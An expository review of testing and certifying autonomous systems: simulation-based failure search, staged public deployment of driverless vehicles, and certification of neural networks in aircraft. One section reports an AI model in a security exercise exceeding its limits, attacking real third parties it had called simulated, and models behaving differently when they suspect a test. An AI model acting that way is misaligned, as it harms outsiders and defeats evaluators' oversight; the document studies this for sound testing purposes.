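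A search is only as realistic as the simulation it starts from, so *Simulation-Based Testing and Runtime Monitoring for Autonomous Robotic Systems* (MazraehKhatiri, 2026) starts from the logs of real drone flights. Its method, Surrealist, first adjusts a simulated scene until the simulated drone behaves much as the real one did. It then makes the scene harder, for example by changing the obstacles, and looks for changes that bring the drone closer to a crash. The first stage also tests the simulator, which is probably missing something if no simulated scene can reproduce a real flight.

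ANYbotics, which makes a four-legged inspection robot, tried an adapted version of the tool for six months. It exposed weaknesses that the company's manual tests had missed, and ANYbotics made it a required check before each release. The company's decision to keep using the tool is good evidence that it finds faults worth fixing, but doesn't show how many it misses.

Detailed simulations are slow, so engineers also train a fast statistical model to predict the simulator's results. Aliashrafi Jodat (2026), in *Advancing Cyber-Physical Systems Testing with Machine Learning*, uses such a model to decide which tests need the full simulation. If the model predicts that a car will stop three metres short of an obstacle, give or take one metre, the program records a pass and skips the full simulation. If it predicts half a metre, give or take one metre, the program runs the full simulation. Across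 systems that included automated driving and aircraft autopilots, this approach needed fewer slow simulations, and its predictions were still accurate.

This saving can make unknown failures harder to find. The model learns from earlier simulations, so it may predict a pass with high confidence for a situation unlike any of them, where an unknown failure is most likely.

A language model can simulate the environment of an AI agent that works on a computer by typing commands. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests agents this way. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), an automated process wrote 100 scenarios, and a language model made up a realistic response to each of the agent's actions. This method suits exploratory testing well because a language model can respond to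 almost any action, while an ordinary simulator can respond only to those its programmers prepared for. However, the language model's responses may not be consistent enough to convince the agent that the environment is real.

### What counts as a failure

All these search programs need a test oracle to determine whether a run has failed, and most also need a measure of how close it came to failing. For two aircraft, both are easy to define because the program can calculate the distance between them. For a delivery robot, an engineer might define failure as contact with a person. A program with that oracle could run for a year without reporting a robot that blocks a curb ramp but touches nobody.

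The engineer could add "blocks a ramp while somebody is waiting to use it", but anyone who can write that has already found the specification gap. Automated search can therefore find situations that no requirement names, but it seldom finds unnamed harms, so developers still need people to watch the machine for those.

Engineers can find some failures without fully defining failure. They can make a change that shouldn't matter, such as adding a parked car on the far side of the street, and check whether the vehicle drives differently. They can also look for warning signs such as erratic movement. MazraehKhatiri found that erratic flying came before up to 89% of a drone's unsafe moments, so a program could pick out erratic flights for a person to review. Both methods produce false alarms, but a person can review fifty flagged runs much faster than fifty thousand unfiltered ones.

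### Simulators and the real world

A failure found in simulation may be impossible in reality. In the ACAS X tests, the simulator left out the early warnings that alert pilots to nearby traffic. These warnings make pilots less likely to fly toward one another by mistake, so some of the simulated near-collisions would be even rarer in reality than the model predicted.

A simulator can also miss failures that would occur in real operation, and this error is more dangerous because nobody sees it. The simulated ACAS X received perfect sensor readings, so the search couldn't find failures caused by bad ones. A car simulator in which pedestrians vanish after a collision could not have revealed that Cruise's taxi would drag one. Engineers can catch false failures by replaying them on a test track, but to find missing ones they have to compare the simulator with real operation and look for events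 it has never produced.

Aliashrafi Jodat found that some simulators give different results when engineers run the same test twice, so a single pass or failure may be due to chance variations in timing.

Even with a perfect simulator, a list of failures wouldn't give a failure rate. By deliberately choosing unlucky events, the search program found near-collisions from 18% of its two-aircraft starting positions. A later prototype of ACAS X had near-collisions in about 0.017% of some six million randomly generated encounters, roughly a thousand times less often. To estimate a rate, engineers have to sample at random or correct for the search's bias, as importance sampling does.

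The likelihood scores can rank failures, but they don't solve this problem. The 4,900 in the drone example compares how likely two exact sequences of gusts are and doesn't give the chance of a crash. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), a review of the field, adds that neither searching for failures nor estimating their rate can guarantee performance, since both may miss some scenarios.

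### Agents that recognise a test

A test is informative only if the machine would behave the same way outside it. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and run cleanly only during them. A capable AI agent may detect a test without being programmed to.

In July 2026, AISI gave Anthropic's model Mythos 5 a security exercise on a simulated network, with access to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the limits of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In the worst case, it tried to slip harmful code into a stranger's software project after writing in its reasoning that the people involved were simulated.

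Järviniemi and colleagues then put eight models through simulated exercises of the same kind. Mythos 5 attempted a complete attack on an outsider in 60% of runs, while two newer Anthropic models did so in 0.3% and 0%. Mythos 5 suspected that its conduct was being tested in only 2% of runs. Anthropic's newer models suspected this much more often, so the researchers couldn't tell whether they behave better or are just better at recognising a test.

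Recognizing a test can also make an agent look worse than it is, because an agent that thinks its surroundings are fake may do things it would avoid in reality. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted a complete attack in 32% of runs, and in 89% it wrote that the responses it received were fabricated. The July incident is a strong argument against dismissing its attacks for that reason, because Mythos 5 had called its targets simulated when they were real.

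Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the agent says it is in a simulation. Good behaviour from an agent that suspects a test deserves less weight.

Testers need to observe what the agent does, not just ask it what it would do. In replays of the incident, when the researchers asked Mythos 5 separately, it often said that an attack would harm a real person, and then attacked when it returned to the task.

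Järviniemi and colleagues rely heavily on what the models wrote while reasoning, which may not reflect what drove their behaviour. They also studied only security exercises. Driving software doesn't write about whether it is in a test, but it could respond to differences between simulated and real camera images, and drive well only in simulation. Developers can check for this by repeating some simulated tests on a track and comparing the results.

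### Recording a failure and making it general

In their experiment, Afzal and colleagues counted a defect only if they could understand the report and reproduce the defect. The record of a simulated failure should include the software and simulator versions, the starting position, and the random seeds. If the simulator is unreliable, the tester should replay the failure several times and record how often it recurs. A failure that recurs in three out of ten replays still needs an explanation.

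The tester next needs to find out which other conditions cause the failure. If the drone hit the wall after two 2σ gusts, the tester can weaken the gusts, lengthen the pause between them, and move the wall. The tester might find that the drone drifts too far whenever the second gust comes within two seconds of the first, whether or not there is a wall. Aliashrafi Jodat automates this step by running many tests near the border between passing and failing, then using a program to summarise the results as rules that an engineer can read.

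Engineers can then write a requirement, for example that the drone must stay within three feet of its path when two gusts of up to 2σ arrive within two seconds. The original failure becomes a test that a certifier can accept. The developer should also test the repair on new pairs of gusts, because a programmer who knows the exact failure may fix only that one.

### Deciding when to stop

Testers measuring a rate can stop once the estimate is precise enough, and AISI has released a tool, optstop, that does this for tests of language models. A search for unknown failures has no such stopping point. Most teams stop when the time or money runs out, which is reasonable as long as they fix the budget in advance and report it, because a team that stops when it likes the results learns very little.

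The rate at which new kinds of failure appear is a better guide than the number of failures. A formula that I. J. Good published in 1953, crediting Alan Turing with the idea, estimates the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind. If random variation has produced 200 failures, which engineers sort into 14 kinds, and five of those kinds have appeared only once, the chance is about 5 in 200, or 2.5%. The formula assumes random sampling, so it doesn't work for adaptive stress testing, which concentrates on areas where the search has already succeeded. It also leaves out failures that the oracle doesn't detect.

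A team can also plant faults and see how many the search finds. If the search misses several, its failure to find other faults is weak evidence that there are none. In Afzal and colleagues' experiment, exploratory testers found an average of about eight defects in a text editor that had at least 25, so one session that finds nothing is weak evidence that software is sound. Even finding every planted fault may not show that a search is thorough, because people tend to plant faults that are easy to find. Hawkins and Alexander suspected that they had done this themselves.

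Before a team stops testing, it should have a second tester try the system. If that tester finds serious failures within an hour, the first one stopped too early. Itkonen and Mäntylä cite a review of testing experiments which found that combining different testers reveals more faults than combining different techniques.

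## Moving from the laboratory to public use in stages

A simulator contains only what somebody has put into it, so developers eventually have to test the system on real streets, among real people. They usually limit the danger by starting with a few machines in an easy place and expanding the trial as results come in. A certifier will trust those results more if the developer decides beforehand which results would justify the next step and which would send the system back.

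### Approving one use in one place

Bakirtzis and colleagues propose a formal version of this, which they call dynamic certification. The regulator approves specific pairs of a use and a context, rather than passing or failing a system as a whole, and keeps revising the list. *Navigating the sociotechnical labyrinth* (Bakirtzis, Aler Tubella and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a drone that begins in rural areas by day and later earns permission to fly at night or over more people. The regulator can also withdraw a permission if the drone's performance gets worse or a new risk is discovered.

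It makes sense to approve a machine and its setting as a pair, because a machine that is safe in one place may be dangerous in another. London and Danks (2018), in *Regulating Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a delivery truck that drives a few fixed routes from a freight terminal. They would evaluate the truck again if its owner started sending it to any address in the city, even though no part of it had changed, because it would meet situations its developers never planned for.

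The developer starts by writing a base model with four parts. For a sidewalk robot, they might look like this:

- **Modules** are the parts of the system and what each one does, such as the software that finds pedestrians in a camera image.
- **Contexts** are the conditions in which the robot should work, such as one neighbourhood in daylight.
- **Mappings** say which behaviour counts as success in each context, such as waiting to one side of a curb ramp.
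- **Variations** are changes in the surroundings that the robot should cope with, such as wet pavement or a crowd leaving a stadium.

All four can be incomplete at first, and the developer can revise any of them. If the robot blocks a ramp, the developer might rewrite the mapping, add a module that recognises ramps, or drop streets with narrow ramps from the contexts. A certifier who sees only a finished robot can usually do little more than restrict where it goes.

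### Three stages of testing

Early-phase testing in a laboratory or simulator checks that the modules together produce the intended behaviour and gives the developer a model that predicts where the system will have trouble. Writing the model can expose conflicting goals, such as delivering quickly and moving slowly through crowds, before anyone builds the robot.

In transitional testing, the system enters a real but tightly controlled setting, such as an industrial park with little traffic. Testers deliberately put it in difficult situations to find the contexts in which it fails and the variations that matter. They use the results to choose the next situations, so this stage is largely exploratory. London and Danks propose starting with ideal conditions and adding difficulty step by step. They give little weight to claims such as two million miles without an accident, because they don't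 show what situations the car encountered.

Confirmatory testing is public use within the approved pairs, under close monitoring that the regulator gradually relaxes. It measures how reliably the system works and whether its criteria for success match those of the people using it. Bakirtzis and colleagues expect this stage to include some exploration too, despite its name.

A system can return to an earlier stage at any time. Suppose a robot in public use keeps meeting skateboarders, which its model doesn't include. The developer returns to the simulator to add them, then to the industrial park to check the new predictions. Meanwhile, the regulator can keep the robot approved for streets where nobody skates. London and Danks expect that a system will often need more transitional or confirmatory testing if an engineer has to intervene and the developer changes the system as a result.

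### A drone that loses its connection

Bakirtzis and colleagues work through an example in which a drone and a ground robot deliver packages in the same few blocks. The drone may fly only while it has a wireless connection. If it loses the connection, it must land where it is, which is dangerous if the robot is there too.

The model simplifies the streets to a grid of intersections. It is a Markov decision process, in which a system moves from one state to the next partly by choice and partly by chance. Each state consists of the drone's position, the robot's position and whether the drone is connected. At each step the drone chooses a move. The robot moves at random, because the drone's designer can't control it, and the connection may also change at random.

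An ordinary Markov decision process needs a number for every chance. A parametric one can leave some of them unknown, in this case two:

- p₁ is the chance that the drone loses its connection and has to land.
- p₂ is the chance that a grounded drone gets its connection back.

The requirement is ¬Crash U Goal, which means "no crash until the drone reaches its goal". A crash occurs whenever the landed drone and the robot are in the same place. For given values of p₁ and p₂, a program called Storm calculates the drone's best choice in every state and the probability that a drone making those choices will meet the requirement.

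The designer knows neither value at first. Bakirtzis and colleagues suppose that the designer assumes they are equal, because both depend on signal strength. Under that assumption, the drone succeeds at least about 93% of the time, whatever the shared value. If later tests show that the two values differ, the designer returns to early-phase testing and repeats the calculation with separate values.

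That first assumption is too optimistic. A weak signal should make the connection drop more often and return more slowly, so p₁ should rise as p₂ falls. An outage lasts 1/p₂ steps on average, which is about seven steps if both values are 0.15. If p₂ is only 0.05, the average is twenty steps, and the robot has much longer to wander into the grounded drone. The 93% figure therefore leaves out the conditions that should worry the designer most. It would also be a poor result for a real service, since up to seven deliveries in a hundred could fail.

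The model is more useful for setting limits. With separate values, the designer can see which combinations give acceptable results and make them a condition of approval. In the example, p₁ must lie between 0 and 0.15. A suburb might meet this condition, while a city full of concrete buildings might not. In the city, the developer could fit a better radio or arrange for more signal towers.

The drone could also land on roofs and cross between them only when it was safe to do so. The model then predicts success for any values of p₁ and p₂. But the drone might wait on a roof for a very long time until the robot left its destination, so Bakirtzis and colleagues suggest adding battery charge to the model. The requirement permits this delay because it sets no deadline, a small gap in the specification that the model helped to reveal.

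A certifier can also test whether p₁ is within its limit. Suppose testers record 100 steps of flight over a new suburb. If the true chance of losing the connection were 15%, they would see eight or fewer losses less than 3% of the time, so eight would be a reasonable maximum for a pass. This assumes that the losses are independent, which they may not be if one tall building causes several. Measuring the crash rate directly would take far more flights, but inferring it from p₁ requires trusting the model, which includes a robot but omits cyclists and children the drone could land on.

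Dynamic certification therefore still uses specification. Its requirements can be stricter than the usual "shall" sentences, because a computer has to be able to check them. Bakirtzis and colleagues give up only the expectation that the list of requirements will be complete before testing starts. But they overstate the result when they write that certification "has ensured" safe behaviour once the model and the tests agree, since the two may agree because they leave out the same thing. If there are no people in the model or in the industrial park where the drone is tested, a drone that would land on people could pass both checks.

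### Safety drivers, limits and exit criteria

California already requires companies to introduce driverless cars in stages. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) announced its current rules in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A company must test with a safety driver and then without one before it applies to run a commercial service. Each testing phase must cover at least 50,000 miles, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles.

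Those 50,000 miles are too few to show much about rare crashes. Human drivers would have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles on the streets where Waymo operates. A phase without an injury crash rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above 60 per million miles (three divided by 50,000), about 16 times the human rate. If a safety driver prevented some crashes, the result is even weaker evidence about the software. The minimum is still useful for exposing frequent faults.

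According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, a test driver must watch the road, the vehicle and the software, and be ready to take over immediately. People find this hard when they rarely have to take over, as Uber's crash in Tempe showed. Millar and Heppner (2023), in *Three Principles for Testing Safety-Critical Robotics and AI In Public*, cite research suggesting that drivers using automated or assistance systems may ignore the road for 45 seconds or more. At 45 mph, a car travels about 900 metres in 45 seconds. Short shifts and a camera that sounds an alarm when the driver looks away can help.

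When a safety driver takes over, developers can't see what the car would have done next, so they need to replay the moment in simulation. Just counting takeovers is less useful. The California DMV used to make companies report every takeover, but dropped the requirement because the count included routine and precautionary ones. Requiring a low count before moving to the next stage would also encourage drivers to wait too long before taking over.

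Companies must now report failures that prevent the software from driving reliably. The industry asked for this change, which removes a lot of noise from the reports. But the new definition centres on malfunctions, so it may leave out cases in which a driver takes over because the car, working as designed, is about to do something dangerous. Those takeovers are some of the best evidence of specification gaps, so developers should study them even if the state doesn't require companies to report them.

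Limits on speed, place and fleet size reduce the harm that an undiscovered fault can do. A car at 25 mph has less than a third of the kinetic energy it has at 45 mph, and a fault in ten robots will probably hurt fewer people before anyone notices it than the same fault in a thousand. California can impose these limits and can also restrict the weather in which the cars operate. It also requires a company to test with a safety driver before testing driverless cars in a new operational design domain, which is close to approving each combination of use and context.

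A developer must also decide which context to try next. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that progress should depend on how easily engineers can check a system rather than on how capable its model is. A robot might therefore start on paths where the main danger is contact, which a sensor can detect, before entering crowded streets, where observers might disagree about whether it is in the way.

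Exit criteria are the results that a system must achieve before it leaves a stage. London and Danks would end transitional testing when the developer believes, and the regulator agrees, that the vehicle can operate independently in its intended setting. California's standard for deployment is also broad. The law firm Covington points out in *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) that testing must satisfy the DMV that the car poses no "unreasonable risk", a term the rules don't define. Broad standards leave room for judgement, but a company eager to launch can convince itself that it has met them.

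Writing narrower criteria before each stage makes this harder. For a delivery robot, they might be:

| Stage | Move on when | Go back when |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | The robot touches nobody in 3,000 randomly chosen trips | Engineers find that the simulator leaves out something common on real sidewalks |
| Closed site with an attendant | It keeps the ramp clear in 300 trials out of 300 with wheelchairs and scooters | It fails in a way the simulator didn't predict |
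| One neighbourhood with close monitoring | It completes 3,000 trips without hurting or trapping anyone | It hurts or traps someone, or residents report a new kind of problem |

The 300 successful trials would show, with 95% confidence, that the robot blocks ramps less than once in 100 attempts under similar conditions. A team can also agree in advance to send the robot back after any failure its model didn't predict, so that exploratory findings have a definite consequence even when nobody could have foreseen them and written a requirement.

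### How far the comparison with drug trials holds

Both proposals borrow from the US Food and Drug Administration, which first approves a drug for limited uses and then approves more as evidence of safety builds up. Bakirtzis and colleagues call this an "existence proof" that dynamic certification can work. The comparison is a good one for new uses and places, because the effects of both drugs and autonomous systems depend on surroundings nobody fully understands, and some problems appear only after wider use begins.

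Limits on use are even easier to enforce for a car than for a drug. American doctors can prescribe an approved drug for conditions it wasn't approved to treat, but software can prevent a car from driving itself outside the approved streets.

Drug trials also compare a new treatment with an existing one. The World Economic Forum (2018) published a proposal to give human drivers and driving software the same scenarios and certify any car that does at least as well as people. Other laboratories could repeat such a test. But a car could beat people in every chosen scenario and still make a mistake that people almost never make. Cruise's taxi made such a mistake when it drove off with a woman underneath.

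The comparison is much weaker for software updates. A drug's active ingredient stays the same throughout a trial, while a developer may change a car's software every week. London and Danks want a new evaluation after any change, including new code. Twenty cars each driving 100 miles a day would need 25 days to cover 50,000 miles, so they would never finish if every weekly update restarted the count.

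California considered a milder rule that would have required companies to submit a revised safety case within ten business days of any "material" change to its core elements. It dropped the idea after commenters objected that "material" was unclear and that the work would be burdensome. Companies still need a permit modification for seven kinds of change, which, according to Covington, include changes to the level of automation and the days of operation.

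A practical compromise is to repeat the fixed tests after every update, run the old and new versions through the same simulated encounters, and release the new version to a few cars first. Even updates that look small need these steps. D'Amour and colleagues found that retraining a network on the same pictures can change how it treats unfamiliar ones.

A bad update can put the same fault in every car in a fleet overnight, whereas a drug's side effects usually vary from patient to patient. But the company can stop the whole fleet within hours, while nobody can take back a drug that patients have already swallowed.

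### Testing on people who haven't agreed to it

The comparison also fails on consent, because a volunteer in a drug trial knows the risks and agrees to take them, while pedestrians and other drivers near a test car have not agreed to any. Passengers at least choose to get in. According to California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), members of the public may ride in test cars if the company takes no payment.

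Millar and Heppner argue that companies should tell people they are part of an experiment, explain the risks and give them a real chance to opt out. Entrepreneur reports a suggestion that an ethics board should perhaps approve road tests beforehand, as it would other research on human subjects.

The blogger jefftk (2019) observes in *Experiments and Consent* that medicine and academia rely on informed consent, while most organisations experiment without it. This custom doesn't show that experimenting without consent is acceptable when the experiment could kill a bystander.

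London and Danks have a better reply. They accept that the concern is legitimate, but point out that some situations appear only in real use, so some learning has to happen in public. They want a regulator who can change or halt the experiment on the public's behalf. We already treat learner drivers in much this way. Pedestrians don't consent to each one but rely on the state to set the conditions. Individual consent would be unworkable on a street, since one resident's refusal could stop every test there.

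This reply works only if the regulator has real power and uses it. In July 2018, four months after the Tempe crash, John Simpson of the campaign group Consumer Watchdog complained in *How dangerous is it testing autonomous vehicles in the real world?* that developers were rushing ahead without adequate enforceable standards (Simpson, 2018). This was a fair criticism of a system that had let Uber decide how closely to supervise its own operators.

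Developers can also argue that successful tests save lives. Waymo's record on serious injuries supports this, but that record did not exist when the tests began, and Uber could have made the same argument in 2018. An expected benefit can justify a small, well-supervised trial, but it does not justify supervising the trial less.

Millar and Heppner's second principle, which doesn't depend on consent, is that people on the road should keep the protection of existing safety features, just as patients in medical research should normally receive the best proven treatment. Uber broke this principle by switching off the Volvo's emergency braking, when it could have solved the radar interference on a closed track first. The principle is less helpful for a sidewalk robot, which has no established safety equipment to keep switched on.

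*Mutual Benefit* (2024) argues that because members of the public share the roads and the risk, companies should share the data their vehicles collect about them. This would also let outsiders check whether a company had met its own exit criteria.

Millar and Heppner's third principle is to report harmful events, possibly with agreed thresholds at which testing must stop. A threshold based only on deaths would stop testing too late, so thresholds should also include warning signs. California's new rules require data on hard braking and on vehicles that get stuck. These data would not necessarily reveal a robot waiting in a curb ramp, so the robot's operator would also need to make it easy for people on the sidewalk to complain.

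## Seeking approval for a learned component in an aircraft

An aircraft maker that wants to put a neural network in the cockpit must satisfy standards designed for hand-written programs. The main software standard, DO-178C, requires developers to trace every piece of code to a requirement and test it. A network gets its behaviour from training data, so engineers have very little to trace. American and European regulators are working on alternatives, but by December 2026 the main new standard was still a draft, and the drafts do not cover functions whose failure could bring down an aircraft.

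### How DO-178C works

DO-178C is an industry standard from 2011. The FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accept it as a way to show that software is fit to fly. Safety engineers first work out the worst thing that could happen if the software failed, and this sets the software's assurance level.

| Assurance level | Worst effect of a failure | Code that the tests must run |
|---|---|---|
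| A | Catastrophic, such as loss of the aircraft | Every condition, shown to matter by itself (MC/DC) |
| B | Hazardous, such as serious injury to a few people | Every decision, with both outcomes |
| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | Every line |
| D | Minor, such as a small inconvenience | No minimum |
| E | None | The standard doesn't apply |

The level depends on what the software does in the aircraft, not on how it works. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) describes a learned system that identifies which lamp is plugged into a socket by measuring the lamp's voltage at several currents. The same system would be level D in the cabin lights and level A in the emergency lights.

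Suppose the software has to warn pilots who are about to land with the wheels up. The work goes like this:

1. Engineers write a high-level requirement, that the software shall sound a warning if the aircraft is below 500 feet with its wheels up.
2. They break it into low-level requirements that a programmer can work from, such as how many low altitude readings in a row should set off the warning.
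3. A programmer writes the code, and the team records which parts of it carry out which requirement.
4. Testers write tests from the requirements, including abnormal cases such as an altimeter that stops sending readings.
5. They run the tests and measure which code has run.

An auditor can follow the links in either direction, from a requirement to its tests or from a line of code back to the reason for it.

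Suppose the tests cover every requirement, but one branch of the code never runs, and that branch silences the warning when the flaps are up. The engineers have to find out why the branch is there, and can't just write a test that runs it. If a requirement calls for it, they are missing a test. If it is sensible but nobody wrote it down, they add a requirement and check it for hazards. If it has no purpose, they delete it. If it is there for another model of aircraft, they show that it can't run by accident on this one. Here, engineers who otherwise work from written requirements look for behaviour that nobody required. A similar review for Ariane 5 might have led engineers to ask why a routine with no use after lift-off was still running.

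### Where a neural network breaks the chain

EASA's 2024 guidance on machine learning includes a worked example of a camera system that guides an aircraft to the runway. Such a system might use a network that takes in an image and outputs the positions of the runway's four corners. Engineers can still write the high-level requirement, for example that the network shall locate each corner to within a certain distance of its true position, in daylight, from up to three miles away.

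Developers can't write low-level requirements for a component that recognizes runways, because nobody can say what a runway looks like in terms of pixels. They collect thousands of labelled photographs instead. If the photographs leave out a condition, such as fresh snow on the runway, a requirement is missing, and a reviewer won't find the gap by reading a list of "shall" sentences.

The next problem is tracing the component back to its requirements. Training might produce a million numerical weights, and Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that people can't interpret them. Engineers therefore can't say which requirement a particular weight serves.

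Coverage also fails as a check for unexplained code, because a single image can give 100% coverage, as with networks in cars. The network may have learned to treat any long pale strip as a runway, including a taxiway or a straight road, but there is no unused branch to reveal this.

Engineers also have to move the network from the powerful machines used for training to a small computer in the aircraft. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that the trained and installed versions can give subtly different results, so testing the first doesn't fully test the second.

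Two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, reviewed the existing standards for aircraft software, hardware and systems in a statement of concerns, AIR6988. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) is the American edition. As Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise it, the main gaps are these:

- The standards make no provision for requirements that take the form of data.
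- A network is only as good as its training data, and gaps in the data can lead to unintended behaviour.
- Conventional testing is poor at predicting or detecting that behaviour.
- Designers and pilots may be unable to explain why a network gave a particular output.
- A network's performance is a matter of probability, and the uncertainty carries over to the conventional systems connected to it.

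The statement concluded that the old methods were not enough on their own. Engineers still need them for the ordinary code around the network.

### A network with a complete specification

Collision avoidance is a rare case in which engineers can specify in detail what a learned component should do. ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for drones, looks up its advice in tables. The full calculation takes up hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers thinned out the table for turns by a factor of about 180, but it still takes up over 2 gigabytes, while a recent flight management computer has only 512 megabytes of memory. Researchers have therefore trained small networks to imitate the tables. A table gives the right answer for every situation in it, so the network has the detailed specification that a runway detector lacks.

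In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) correct the network's mistakes before flight by running it on every entry in the table and storing the entries it gets wrong in a second, much smaller table. In flight, the computer checks the small table first and uses the network only if it finds nothing there. Their preferred networks were right on at least 97% of entries on their own. For turns, the network and small table together took up almost a thousand times less space than the original table and matched it on every entry.

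The match holds only at the points in the table. If the table has entries for 1,000 and 1,100 feet and the other aircraft is 1,040 feet away, the computer must either round to an entry or rely on an answer that nobody has checked. An earlier version of the method covered whole regions between the points, but only for a small part of the problem, with both aircraft at fixed speeds. Christensen and colleagues also worked with a simplified, open-source system, and the full tables are up to 10,000 times larger.

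A perfect copy also repeats any bad advice in the original. Adaptive stress testing found near-collisions in prototypes of ACAS X that involved no neural network. The method doesn't help with a runway detector, because no table lists the right answer for every possible photograph.

### The planned standard and EASA's proposal

A joint committee of SAE and EUROCAE, formed in 2019, is writing a standard for learned components, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in America. When the committee presented a draft in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), it was working through about 1,800 comments and aimed to publish in June 2026. The committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026.

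The draft keeps DO-178C for conventional code and adds a process for the learned part. Engineers write requirements for the component and for its data. They split the data into sets for training, validation and final testing, then train the network and verify it. After installing it on the aircraft's hardware, they check that it still performs as it did. EASA calls this approach learning assurance. It means planned work to find and correct errors in the learning process, and to show that the component meets its requirements and performs adequately on data not used to train it.

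EASA published its own proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 and took comments until 10 March 2026. It applies the European Union's AI Act to aviation. EASA (2026), in a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, sorts AI by how much it leaves to people:

| AI level | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers or analyses information, with no link to a decision | Sorting old maintenance records |
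| 1 | Helps a person to understand or decide | Suggesting a route around a storm |
| 2 | Acts under a person's oversight | Adjusting the autopilot while the pilot watches |
| 3 | Acts with little or no human intervention | Flying a cargo drone with nobody supervising |

The proposal covers levels 1 and 2. Developers have to define the operational design domain of each system and show that their data represent it. They must be able to trace where the data came from, check the labels, and keep the test data independent of the training data. EASA's guidance also calls for a measurable limit on how much worse the network might do on new data.

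According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), EASA wants evidence that the domain contains no safety gaps, and suggests dividing it into boxes and checking each one. This is reasonable for a system with three or four inputs, but describing a runway approach with eight factors, such as distance, sun height and visibility, and dividing each into ten bands produces 100 million boxes. A million photographs would leave at least 99% of them empty. Luettig and colleagues tried the 2024 guidance on their lamp system and found that it lacked detail on how to satisfy its objectives.

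Both drafts leave out the most critical functions. Engineers can't use ED-324 for anything above assurance level C. According to *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a post on the drone regulation blog 120magl, EASA's proposal excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic. It also excludes systems that combine learning with hand-written logic if they have a high safety impact, and AI tools that verify other systems unless a person checks the results independently.

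Neither draft allows a system to keep learning in flight. EASA told the aviation trade publisher Halldale, for its article *Navigating the Runway*, that learning must happen offline and that updates must go through a documented change process. The FAA also limits its first approvals to networks that stay fixed after training. This restriction is easy to defend, because a network that changed itself in flight would be a new system with no test record, and after a crash investigators might not be able to reconstruct the version that was flying.

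ED-324 also does not cover reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, even when training ends before takeoff. EASA (2026) added reinforcement learning and AI level 3 to draft guidance released in June 2026. EUROCAE plans to report by June 2027 on what ED-324 would need in order to cover reinforcement learning. Meanwhile, European applicants can use a special condition, EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), which requires them to meet each applicable objective in the agency's guidance.

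The FAA started with individual projects instead of a general framework. Collins Aerospace proposed a small network that suggests a cruising altitude to the pilots, and the FAA and the company agreed on what evidence would be enough. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, present this as proof that existing procedures can handle a learned component. It is a useful precedent but an easy case, because the function is level D and a pilot can ignore a poor suggestion.

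### What exploratory results can count towards

Suppose testers use a program to vary the sun, rain and approach angle in simulated images, and find that the runway detector mistakes a wet taxiway at sunset for the runway. In 2017, an Air Canada crew in San Francisco made a similar mistake and almost landed on a taxiway where four airliners were waiting.

The developer could use the finding as part of its evidence of robustness. EASA suggests that regulators ask whether the evidence covers "normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions", and a search is a good way to find edge cases. Testers can vary the images further and report how low the sun has to be before the errors begin. The FAA expects developers to set requirements for a network's sensitivity, meaning how much its output changes when its input changes slightly, and testers can search for the images where a slight change affects the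 output most.

The finding can also lead to a new requirement, or to a narrower operational design domain that excludes wet runways when the sun is low. It may change the safety assessment as well. If the team had assumed a wrong answer would only add to the pilots' workload, they might have to raise the component's assurance level, possibly beyond what the drafts allow.

Engineers will probably want to photograph real wet taxiways at sunset and retrain the network on the photographs. They have to keep some out of the training set, because an image the network has trained on is no longer an independent test.

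The developer can't use the images from the search to estimate how often the detector fails, and still needs a separate sample of ordinary approaches for that. A search also can't replace tracing requirements and measuring coverage in the conventional code around the network. If an exploratory test runs an untested branch, the engineers still have to find the requirement that explains that branch. A long search that finds no errors can support a claim of robustness if the developer reports how the program searched and for how long, but it doesn't show that the domain has no gaps.

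### Whether strict traceability is worth its cost

Luettig and colleagues credit rigorous certification for making aviation one of the safest ways to travel for decades. Pilot training, maintenance and backup systems also contributed, so we can't tell from the safety record alone how much DO-178C helped. The kind of software problem that has caused accidents is more telling. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from one sensor. The code did what Boeing had specified. Boeing had rated an unintended activation as "major" in normal flight because it assumed pilots would quickly recognise and counter it.

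DO-178C seems good at making code match its requirements, but much less good at catching requirements that are wrong. A developer who replaces code with a network loses much of the assurance that the software matches its requirements, and wrong requirements are still hard to catch. This is a strong reason for caution at levels A and B. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, went further, telling Halldale that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical work in aviation.

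Critics reply that leaving a function out also carries risk. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who all work for manufacturers, want helicopters that can locate casualties in difficult conditions and detect unforeseen obstacles. Conventional programming is poor at both tasks. If a crew flies into a cable that a network would have spotted, investigators are unlikely to blame the certification rules. EASA's answer is to let low-risk uses advance faster. Its proposal encourages "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas", as quoted in AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025). That would help a system that advises on altitude more than one that steers around cables.

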